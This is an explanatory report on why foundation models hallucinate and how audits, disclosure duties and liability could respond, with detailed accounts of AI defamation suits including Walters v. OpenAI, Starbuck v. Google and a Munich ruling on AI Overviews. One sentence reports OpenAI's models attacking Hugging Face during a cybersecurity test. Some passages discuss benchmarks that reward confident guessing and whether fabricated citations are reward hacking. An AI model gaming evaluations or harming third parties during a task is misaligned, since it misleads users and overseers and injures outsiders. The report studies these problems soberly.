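# Third-party audits, disclosure requirements and liability for AI hallucinations in the regulation of foundation models

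## What hallucinations are and how regulators can respond

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that companies can adapt to many uses. GPT, Claude and Gemini are families of foundation models, each used in a chatbot and many other products. The developer is the company that trains the model and makes it available. A deployer is a company or professional that uses the model, such as a shop with a chatbot on its website or a lawyer who drafts documents with a chatbot. One company can be both, as Google is when it develops Gemini and places AI-written summaries above its search results.

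Foundation models sometimes present a false or unsupported statement as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. All three answers had the wrong title and year, though each looked like a library record.

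Lawmakers and courts can try to limit the damage from such outputs mainly through outside audits, required disclosure, and liability for the harm. How much these measures can achieve depends partly on why models hallucinate, since a rule can only require what a developer is able to do.

### Why models hallucinate

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer fits the model to a huge body of text by having it predict each next word. The result is a probability for every possible string of words. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, proved that this process yields errors even if the training text contains none. Their proof compares writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The error rate in the model's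 own writing then has a floor:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. The fraction is also tiny for a birthday, which has 364 possible wrong dates. That leaves the first term, so a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will write falsehoods at roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements.

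Whether a fact falls into that category depends on how often it occurs. Models rarely get spelling or country capitals wrong, because spelling follows recurring patterns and capitals appear in the training text many times. A private person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear only once, in an obituary. According to the proof, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) support this: hallucination rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts seen once. The rule explains invented references less well, since published works usually get many mentions and models still make them up. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the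 work published in *Nature*, suggests that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

After pretraining, developers refine the model in a second stage, post-training, which removes many errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

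Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on four leading models, in which the model generates two answers and abstains if they conflict. On 4,326 factual questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%, but its score under a rule that subtracts a point for each error rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models also became less accurate but scored higher under this rule. A developer that adopts the remedy therefore looks worse on accuracy, the usual headline number, although its model makes fewer false statements. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself. If an error loses three points, for example, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%.

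Several researchers doubt that better scoring would help much. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that the cause is the transformer, the network design behind these models. They say a transformer only continues text and has nothing in it that registers when a fact is missing, so only an external fact-checking system can stop hallucination. Measurements from inside the networks count against the claim that they register nothing about missing facts. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small open models and measured, before the first word of a reply, whether each leaned towards answering or abstaining. This leaning separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in all 30 combinations of model and test, although the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models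 therefore have some information about what they don't know, and training can make more use of it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

The more awkward objection is that models that withhold uncertain answers would also withhold many correct ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) accept that models carry signals of confidence but consider them too weak to separate true answers from false ones cleanly. In their simulation, with signals of typical strength, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. They would rather have models give uncertain answers and express their doubt honestly than withhold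 those answers.

No one has yet shown that training rewards cause hallucinations in the models people use. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models saved at successive stages of training. Fabrication of citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be steepest where fabrication is most tempting, but it was not. The models could also have fabricated citations simply because they were complying with a request for sources, and the study did not vary the reward during training. A review, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), also treats the incentive explanation as a hypothesis and calls for experiments that assign rewards at random.

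The account of pretraining is therefore better supported than the account of tests. Both have much the same practical implication for regulators, which is that developers can lower the hallucination rate, usually by giving up some useful answers, but nobody can promise a rate of zero. Current rates vary widely by test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of about 30% for the best model it tested in February, with web search switched on, in long conversations about law, medicine, research and coding.

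### What harm false outputs do

A false statement about an identifiable person can damage that person's reputation. Few people would be troubled by an invented dissertation title, but an invented fraud charge could lead to someone losing a job. Victims often have trouble finding out about the statement because the chatbot produces it in somebody else's private conversation.

Financial losses from hallucinations usually occur because a person relied on the output. In two such cases, the professionals who passed on the false material paid, rather than the developer. Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee of roughly AU$440,000 for a government-commissioned review that contained fabricated references and an invented quotation, according to Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*. Voss also reports a US sanctions order of more than $110,000 against two attorneys whose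 briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases.

Acting on a false output about a drug dose or a machine can cause physical injury. The stakes vary greatly with the setting. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity, which is dangerous if it is too high. A single hallucination rate does not reflect that difference.

Catastrophic harm is mostly a separate problem from hallucination. American state laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of mass casualties or very large property damage. They apply to frontier models, meaning foundation models above a legal threshold of computing power (in Illinois, more than 10^26 training operations). Someone who wants to build a weapon needs correct instructions, so a model that invents steps is less useful to them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test (Forlini,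 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*). Their skill at breaking into computers made the attack possible. A hallucination could still cause a catastrophe, for example if an engineer ran a power grid on a false reading, but a law that halved the hallucination rate would leave most catastrophic risk unchanged.

### What each instrument must achieve

In a third-party audit, a body independent of the developer examines whether the developer meets stated requirements. The audit may include evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, but the auditor can also inspect records and question staff. An audit reduces harm only if it finds a real problem and someone then acts on it.

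Two postgraduate students recruited by Fan and colleagues needed about ten hours to check some 120 claims from ten answers for hallucinations, because a citation can be genuine even when the cited paper doesn't contain the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of their judgments about content. An automated checker matched their consensus on 87.9%, which is accurate enough to make checking large samples practical, though it makes some mistakes. Auditors usually can't act on the results themselves. The developer has to fix the model, a regulator has to order it to, or customers have to leave, so a confidential report has no effect if the developer ignores it.

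Disclosure requirements are legal duties to give specified information to the public, a regulator or business customers. The information might be a hallucination rate or a safety framework, which is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. Such a duty reduces harm only if the information is true, someone reads it, and the reader acts differently as a result, for instance by choosing another model or checking its output.

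Even the first condition can be hard to verify. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced its GPT-6 Astra model with a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Forlini found from archived copies of the page that the figure was 2% by 5:20 that afternoon and 4.2% again by the next day. OpenAI said that evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the accompanying technical document did not even give the number of test questions. An outsider could not have worked out which figure was right. A disclaimer that outputs may be wrong does not need this kind of verification because it is always true, but for the same reason it does not help users decide which answers to check.

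Liability makes someone pay for harm or stop causing it. It prevents harm only if it falls on a party able to prevent it, and several parties can prevent harm from hallucinations. Developers can train models to abstain when an answer is uncertain. A deployer can restrict a chatbot to questions that its own documents answer, or have staff review the replies, and a lawyer can look up the cases before filing. The fine on the two attorneys gives other lawyers a reason to check citations but gives the developer almost no reason to reduce the number of false ones its model produces. A contract between developer and deployer can also shift the cost from one to the other, however a court rules on the victim's claim.

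Audits and disclosure duties apply before anyone has been harmed, so they impose costs on careful developers as well as careless ones, and the regulator has to decide in advance what to look for. Liability applies afterwards, when a court can examine a particular output and a particular loss. It still influences conduct beforehand if developers expect victims to notice, sue and win. That expectation is weak where losses are small and scattered. Liability also fails to deter catastrophes adequately, because the damage may exceed everything the company owns.

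Legal systems also differ in what a victim must prove. Under fault-based liability, the defendant pays only if it acted carelessly or worse. Both sides could draw on the research on causes. The victim could argue that the two-answer remedy was an easy precaution the developer failed to take, and the developer could reply that the remedy also suppresses correct answers. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, as when a defective product injures its buyer, although the victim must still show that the product caused the damage. It can therefore cover some errors that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, but it may also lead developers to withhold useful answers or leave a market.

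A successful claimant may receive damages (money for harm already done), an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it), or both. An injunction can protect a victim from repeated harm, but hallucinations make injunctions hard to draft. When Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, it produced three different dates, all wrong. An order against one exact sentence would not cover the next variant, and a developer may be unable to comply with an order against every false statement about a person.

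The table matches each class of harm with the instruments that suit it best.

| Harm | Part that hallucination plays | Best-suited instruments | Likeliest point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to reputation | Direct: a false claim about a person | Liability, with an injunction against repetition | The victim never learns of the output |
| Financial loss | Someone relies on a wrong answer | Liability; disclosure to business customers | The loss is too small to sue over |
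| Injury | Someone acts on a wrong answer | Liability; audits before risky uses | The victim cannot prove the cause |
| Catastrophic harm | Usually none | Audits; disclosure of safety frameworks | Nobody acts on the findings |

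## Two American defamation suits: Walters v. OpenAI and Starbuck v. Google

Defamation law covers false statements that damage a person's reputation, so it is an obvious option for someone whom a chatbot has linked to an invented crime. Nine such suits had reached American courts by June 2026, according to *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on law professor Eugene Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. Judges have ruled in two of them at different stages. In Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia judge examined the evidence and ruled for the developer in May 2025. In Starbuck v. Google, a Delaware judge let a claim go forward in July 2026, before either side had produced any evidence.

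### What a claimant must prove

The elements of defamation differ slightly between states. Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five for Delaware:

- The statement is defamatory, meaning that it tends to harm a reputation.
- The defendant published it to a third party.
- It refers to the claimant.
- The third party would understand that it is defamatory.
- The claimant suffered injury.

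In defamation law, a statement is "published" once at least one person other than the claimant reads it, so a chatbot's private reply can count. People who ask a chatbot about themselves and get a list of invented crimes have no defamation claim unless somebody else also receives the falsehood.

The claimant must also show fault. A private person usually has to prove negligence (carelessness). The Constitution might permit strict liability for statements on purely private matters, but almost all states require negligence anyway, as Volokh notes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*.

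Public figures must meet a much higher standard. Since New York Times v. Sullivan in 1964, the US Supreme Court has required them to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, the test does not require spite. The proof must be "clear and convincing", which is stricter than the usual civil standard of more likely than not. If the defendant is a company, the claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind, not just that someone else in the company did.

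### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two syndicated radio shows about gun rights and is a media spokesman for the Second Amendment Foundation. Fred Riehl, a journalist on the foundation's board, gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint in a lawsuit involving the foundation and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its funds. *Defamation in the AI Age*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that Walters was not a party to the lawsuit and that nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

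Riehl had good reasons to distrust the reply. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link and had no information about the period of the lawsuit. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes produced fiction, and he had seen OpenAI's general disclaimers. Within about 90 minutes, he established that the accusation was false.

Walters sued in June 2023. In January 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case, without explaining why. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. She gave three independent grounds.

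The first was meaning. A statement is defamatory in Georgia only if a reader could have "reasonably understood" it as describing actual facts about the claimant, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), another law firm's summary. Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the disclaimers and knew that ChatGPT had no access to the document, would not have taken the accusation as fact without checking it. She also relied on the fact that Riehl himself had not believed it.

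The second ground was fault, where Walters lost on both negligence and actual malice. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would hallucinate. In passages quoted in Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, since a developer would be liable for its model's mistakes however much care it took. Walters also lacked the evidence he needed of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

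Walters was also a public figure whose show, by his own account, had 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment, so even proof of negligence would not have been enough. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to reduce hallucinations as industry-leading, and Walters offered no expert of his own. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the reply to Riehl would probably be false.

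The third ground was damages. Walters conceded at his deposition that the false statement had caused him no loss. The ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, reported that he could not obtain punitive damages, which punish a defendant, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction. Presumed damages, which a court awards without proof of loss, would also have required actual malice because the accusation concerned a matter of public interest.

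Any one of the three grounds was enough for OpenAI to win, so the judgment would stand even if Cason was wrong about disclaimers. It comes from a trial court and doesn't bind judges elsewhere. Goldman, a law professor, considers the case so weak that it offers only limited guidance. He also sees a problem in measuring care by industry practice, because a company of OpenAI's size largely sets that practice. OpenAI will therefore always pass the test, but its smaller competitors might not.

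A better-prepared claimant could identify a specific precaution, as Walters did not, such as the two-answer remedy that Kalai and colleagues tested. A court could then compare the developer's conduct with that alternative.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, filmmaker and journalist who lives in Tennessee, sued Meta in April 2025 over false statements by its AI. They settled in August, without a ruling that other claimants could use, and Starbuck went on to advise Meta on AI bias. In October he sued Google for $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

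Adams's opinion lists 22 outputs from Google's AI, dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Nine describe sexual misconduct or assault, or accusations of it, including the rape of a minor. Four place Starbuck at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Others give him a criminal record, a restraining order obtained by an ex-wife who does not exist, and a guilty plea after he shot a man in the leg. Starbuck alleges that the AI also made up sources for its claims. Google does not contend that any of the 22 statements is true.

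Starbuck had complained long before the first of these outputs. In December 2023 he posted on X about false statements from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again on 22 February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help, had failed and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first five outputs on the list appeared two days after the second letter. A Google spokesperson said publicly that the suit mostly concerned Bard hallucinations the company had dealt with in 2023, but every output on the list is from 2025.

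Google asked the court to dismiss the suit. At that stage a judge assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Under Delaware's very low standard, a claim can proceed if success is "reasonably conceivable". Federal courts apply a stricter test, which requires the claim to be plausible, so a federal judge might have dismissed a similar complaint. Google argued that Starbuck had failed to allege publication, actual malice and damages. On 24 July 2026 Adams rejected all three arguments.

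#### Publication

If Starbuck was the only person to receive the 22 outputs, he has no case. To show that others saw them, he relied partly on an alleged output from Google's AI stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google pointed out that Starbuck portrays the AI as unreliable in his complaint and then asks the court to believe this figure. Adams replied that she could not assume, against the claimant, that the AI never produced a true statement. It might have tracked its users, counted them correctly and given the figure without manipulation by Starbuck.

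The number is very weak evidence. A language model can make up a seven-digit figure just as it can make up a birthday, and nothing in the opinion indicates that the chatbot had access to Google's usage records. Adams nevertheless called the allegation the "necessary link" between the listed outputs and their recipients. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions, Starbuck should be able to replace the figure with data from Google's logs, if those logs exist.

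The complaint also alleges, more conventionally, that Starbuck's children and colleagues received false outputs. According to the complaint, a woman asked him whether the assault allegations were true, and another person told him they believed he had taken part in the riot. Adams held that Starbuck did not yet have to name these two people. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that his client would eventually have to name them and that they would have to testify.

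Google also cited Walters, where the reader's disbelief had helped to defeat the claim. Adams declined to follow it because Delaware does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement, and because the Georgia court had ruled after discovery, with evidence of what Riehl had seen and known.

#### Actual malice

Both sides accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that Starbuck is a public figure. A claimant can support an allegation of actual malice with circumstantial evidence, such as a fabricated story, a motive to harm or a refusal to correct a known error. Starbuck relied mainly on his complaints to Google. Adams had not seen the two letters, so she did not know which statements they identified. She held it was enough that the letters might have listed the same 22 accusations and reached the people who police the AI's outputs, and that those people might then have done nothing.

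Starbuck also relied on the chatbot's statement that Google had given it a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics its executives dislike. Google argued that manipulative prompts had produced this text. Adams called the theory sensational but declined to rule out, without discovery, that the AI could examine its own programming and report on it accurately. This is the least persuasive part of the case. A chatbot trained on public text would have no obvious access to Google executives' intentions, and a leading question can easily produce such a statement. The letters are much better evidence because they don't depend on the chatbot's output.

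#### What the ruling leaves open

The damages argument failed because Starbuck described fears for his own and his family's safety. Tennessee does not presume damages as Delaware sometimes does, but emotional distress is enough in both states, so Adams did not need to choose between their laws.

She did not decide whether Google's warnings to users defeat the claim. The complaint didn't mention any warnings, and Google had not shown which ones appeared to the people who received the statements about Starbuck. Google had assumed for this motion that an AI's output can be defamatory, and she stated in a footnote that she took no position on whether such claims are viable. No later ruling in the case had appeared by early December 2026.

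### Whether a general warning defeats liability

*Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023) makes the most detailed case against relying on disclaimers. Volokh also published the article in parts on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. In one of those posts, *Large Libel Models*, he first argues that a user who accepts a chatbot's contractual terms may give up some of their own rights, but not those of a stranger whom the chatbot defames.

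Volokh notes that in ordinary libel cases, expressing doubt about a claim generally does not prevent liability. A newspaper that calls a named man a child molester cannot escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate. People who repeat a rumor are liable even if they identify it as a rumor and say they do not believe it. Courts needed to create exceptions, such as a privilege to warn a friend that an employee may be a thief, only because the general rule is so strict. Labeling a text as fiction does avoid liability, because the text then makes no factual claim. Developers don't use that label, since they sell their chatbots as useful sources of information.

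Besides pointing to its disclaimers in Walters, OpenAI suggested that ChatGPT's outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really be statements of fact, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. This argument is too broad, because it would cover every sentence a language model writes, including the correct ones that users pay for. Defamation depends on how a reader would understand the words, regardless of how a program selected them.

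Volokh's examples are hard to reconcile with a broad reading of Walters and fit a narrow one better. Besides the standing notice at the bottom of the screen, Riehl received warnings during his conversation that ChatGPT could not see the document it was summarizing. He also had inside knowledge of the foundation. A customer who searches for a local builder and finds an invented lawsuit at the top of the results has no such warnings or knowledge. If a general notice were enough even in that case, suits of this kind would be pointless, as Goldman observes, because every developer can display one. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that a Munich court has rejected Google's argument that users know to verify AI answers.

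General warnings may also become less effective as models improve. According to a passage Volokh quotes in *Large Libel Models*, Reason's index of his posts, users come to trust a model that is usually right, which makes its remaining errors more dangerous. A court asking what a reasonable reader would believe may therefore reach a different conclusion about a 2026 chatbot than Cason did about the ChatGPT of 2023.

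### Whether notice creates knowledge, and whose knowledge counts

A developer seldom knows in advance that its model will accuse a particular person of a particular crime, so actual malice is almost impossible to prove for a first output. Volokh argues in the Volokh Conspiracy post on knowing falsehood that this changes once the victim complains, because somebody at the company then knows that the statement is false, or at least has strong reason to check. He compares the developer to a newspaper reporter whose subject calls to deny a story. In Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton (1989), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper's deliberate avoidance of the truth could amount to actual malice. Nobody at the paper had listened to tapes that the claimant had made available and that could have cleared him.

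Volokh proposes a filter that runs after the model has written its reply. The developer would keep a table of assertions that it knows to be false, such as "R.R. pleaded guilty to fraud". A program would compare each new reply with the table and remove matches before the user saw them. The model would not need retraining. Volokh admits that the filter would miss some variants and block some harmless sentences. He would require only reasonable steps, and a company that claimed even those were impractical would have to prove it.

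Volokh would not apply this duty to every complaint. When a model accurately reports an allegation from a credible source and the subject disputes it, he doubts that the developer should have to investigate. Without that limit, people could use complaints to suppress true reports about themselves. The duty suits cases where the model invents a quotation or conviction, because a quick search can show that no source contains it.

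The Starbuck outputs show how difficult the filter would be to design. Suppose the letters of July and August 2025 complained about invented sexual assaults. A filter for those accusations would not have stopped the October story about the shooting. Google could argue that it did not know this story was false, because nobody had reported it and it may not have existed when the letters were sent. Starbuck could reply that Google knew its AI kept inventing crimes about him and was reckless to let it keep answering questions about his criminal record. Cason rejected a similar argument about hallucination in general, but repeated false claims about one named person are a far more specific problem. Developers could respond by blocking every criminal allegation about anyone who complains, but this would also block true ones.

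The requirement to show that a responsible person had the necessary state of mind raises a separate difficulty. At a newspaper, that person is usually the reporter or an editor, but no Google employee wrote or approved the sentences about Starbuck. The model has no state of mind that could substitute for an employee's. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), a law-review article, cautions that words such as "hallucinate" and "lie" do not mean that an AI acts consciously or with purpose.

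Google argued that Starbuck could not use letters to its legal department to show what its engineers knew. Adams was not convinced that the legal department was separate from the group responsible for policing outputs, particularly because managing such a system is a team effort. She left the question for discovery, and Starbuck will still have to prove who knew what. If only engineers' knowledge counts, developers could protect themselves by keeping complaints away from their engineers. They will all need a process for passing complaints to someone who can act on them if a letter to the lawyers is enough.

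Volokh finds a precedent in the liability of bookshops. A bookshop owner becomes liable for a libelous book written by someone else if he continues to sell it after learning what it contains. Volokh considers the case against developers stronger, because they build the program that produces the falsehood and can reduce the risk. On this view, the relevant decision is the human one, made after the complaint, about whether to block the statement.

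Holding developers liable only after they have been notified of an output would give them a reason to respond to complaints, but it would do little for victims who learn of the output too late to complain.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Two federal protections could still defeat or narrow these claims. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content someone else supplied. If a Facebook user libels a neighbor, the neighbor can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The statute does not protect a service from liability for content it helped create.

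The argument for applying Section 230 to chatbots is that a model responding to a user's prompt only rearranges what others wrote, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. This argument is strongest when the output accurately repeats a false accusation from a real page, and weak for hallucinations, because no other person supplied the accusation. Volokh and his fellow law professor Jane Bambauer say the statute gives AI-generated content no protection in *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion recorded six days after the Starbuck ruling. Neither Walters nor the Starbuck ruling depended on whether Section 230 applied, and Google did not include it among its three arguments for dismissal.

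The actual malice rule comes from the First Amendment. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, argues that the amendment probably protects AI output too, but that the established exception for defamation also applies. He likens a developer that builds a program to give reliable answers to a publisher that founds a newspaper to produce reliable reporting. Readers also have an interest in receiving the answers, whether or not anyone is expressing a view through them. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) treats the developer's choices about training data and guardrails as the expression.

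Jack Balkin, another First Amendment scholar, would treat AI output more like commercial advertising, which receives less protection when it is false or misleading. If courts agreed, legislatures might have more freedom to impose liability for false outputs, perhaps even without proof of actual malice. The comparison has some force because companies sell chatbots by subscription. One objection is that people use chatbots to ask about politicians and court cases, the subjects that the actual malice rule was meant to keep open to debate.

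Developers can't easily use both protections at once, because presenting an answer as their own expression makes it harder to describe that answer as content somebody else supplied.

The policy objection to liability is its cost. Volokh concedes in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that once courts allow some claims, many more will follow, "sound or not". His 2023 article adds that judges and juries without technical training may have to decide which model designs are feasible, though they already do this for cars and medicines. John Goldberg, a tort law scholar at Harvard, agrees that developers are substantially more exposed than traditional internet platforms. In a review quoted in Volokh's *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, he considers the prospects for liability "in some ways less grim" than Volokh supposes.

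### Other American suits

Later claims involve different kinds of error. Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X over summaries of a real case against him. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused him of fraud in a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had sold the tokens without registering them but never ruled on fraud in his case, and he settled without admitting the allegations. According to the Volokh Conspiracy post on the two suits, Grok, the chatbot from X's AI business, attributed a finding of fraud to both a federal court and the SEC. Grybniak alleges that the false statements continued after he reported them. A filter would have difficulty correcting this error because it would have to remove the invented court finding but leave the genuine accusation.

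In Murray v. Alphabet, a Utah man alleges that Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, included sex-crime accusations against him that appear in no other source. The case moved from state to federal court in May 2026, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* Jimmy Keene, whose life inspired the television series *Black Bird*, has also sued Google over outputs that allegedly described him as a convicted murderer serving a life sentence.

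Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has the most promising facts. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers explained that Google searches had led them to believe the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government body had ever sued it. The complaint alleges that Google's AI Overview cited several sources, none of which contained the accusation. One customer withdrew from a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the statements were false.

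Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. No court has tested those figures yet. Google tried to move the case to federal court in June 2025, 87 days after receiving a letter that stated the $24.7 million claim. The deadline was 30 days, so a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts in January 2026, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains. Published reports up to early December 2026 show no later ruling in either Wolf River or Murray. Volokh considers Wolf River's claim considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company does not appear to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. If the court agrees that Wolf River is not a public figure, the company will probably need to prove only that Google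 was negligent.

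## The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

Walters lost partly because he could not show that anyone at OpenAI was at fault, and Starbuck still has to show that Google was. German courts can forbid a false statement without proof of fault. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I granted two publishers such an order against Google over its AI Overviews, holding that the overviews were Google's own statements (LG München I, 2026). The order is only interim, and four days later a Berlin court took a different view of the same feature.

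### The overviews and the complaints

The first claimant is a Munich publishing house with 12 imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The second is its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. When someone typed "Verlagshaus24" into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam".

On 20 January 2026 a search for the two terms produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It connected the publisher with other companies and with subscription traps, in which customers sign up for paid subscriptions without realizing it. It said that the firm often changed its name to make itself harder to trace, and it advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A second search on 26 January also produced a "Yes", followed by an account of unexpected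 bills for "Premium Gold packages" after telephone calls that many recipients could not remember.

Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about other companies and never mentioned either publisher. The publishers submitted an affidavit that they had no connection with those companies, and Google offered no evidence to the contrary. According to PPC Land, the affidavit came from the Association of German Publishers and Booksellers.

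The publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February, by letter and by email, demanding that it stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyer to an online form, so the lawyer submitted the complaint again. A search on 10 February still produced a largely similar overview. Google asked for more information on 24 February. By the time of the judgment, the overview had changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

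### Why the court treated the overview as Google's statement

The publishers relied on the German Civil Code and on a constitutional right that protects a company's reputation. Under these rules, a court can order anyone to stop unlawfully interfering with that right, even if they were not careless. The publishers therefore did not have to prove what Google's staff knew about the two overviews or that a better-designed model would have avoided the mistake.

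The publishers had to show that Google was responsible for the text. German law distinguishes a direct infringer, who causes the harm by its own conduct, from an indirect infringer, who contributes to someone else's. Courts have usually treated search engines as indirect infringers. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine has to act on a page it links to only after receiving specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. Google argued that the same rule covered AI Overviews, and that the publishers' letter had not revealed an obvious violation.

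The court decided that Google was a direct infringer for two main reasons. First, the overviews did more than display what Google had found. They added a structure that did not come from the linked pages: a "Yes" in answer to the question, headings such as "Characteristics of the alleged scam", and advice at the end. Second, Google had introduced the AI and alone could influence its algorithms, so the court attributed the results to Google.

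The second reason, to which the court gave the most weight, was that the overviews contained claims found in none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the other companies or contained the allegation that they frequently changed names. These claims were hallucinations in the sense used here, although they seem to stem from a real warning that the model attached to the wrong business.

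The ruling covers more than hallucinations. Some of the other accusations, such as the claim that the publisher ignored written inquiries, may have been based on customer reviews. The court held Google responsible for those as well, because Google had expressed them in words that did not appear in the reviews. On that reasoning, an overview that paraphrases someone else's false accusation could also count as Google's statement.

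The court also held that Google could not use the hosting privilege in the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, because it was doing more than hosting. The privilege shields a service that stores other people's content, such as a social network, from liability for illegal material until the service learns of it. The court noted that the act leaves national courts free to order a service to end a violation, so the privilege might not have stopped an injunction. Classifying Google as a direct infringer probably mattered more for the 2018 rule on search engines, which would have required an obvious violation.

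### Google's defenses

At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI-generated information blindly and can check it against the links. The court replied that people remain liable for a statement even if a reader could disprove it with further research. German press law already applies this principle to readers who see only a newspaper's front-page headlines, so a publisher cannot rely on a correction inside the paper if the headline makes a complete claim on its own. The court considered an overview equally complete and found no indication in it that the content might be unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to open every link to check it.

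This leaves some room for a defense based on disclaimers. *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, a commentary by the law firm TCI Rechtsanwälte, notes that overviews now end with a line of small gray text saying that AI responses may include mistakes. The judgment does not make clear whether the line was there in January. The firm doubts that a notice at the end is enough and suggests a prominent one at the top. Even that might fail, since the court's point about further research does not depend on where a warning appears.

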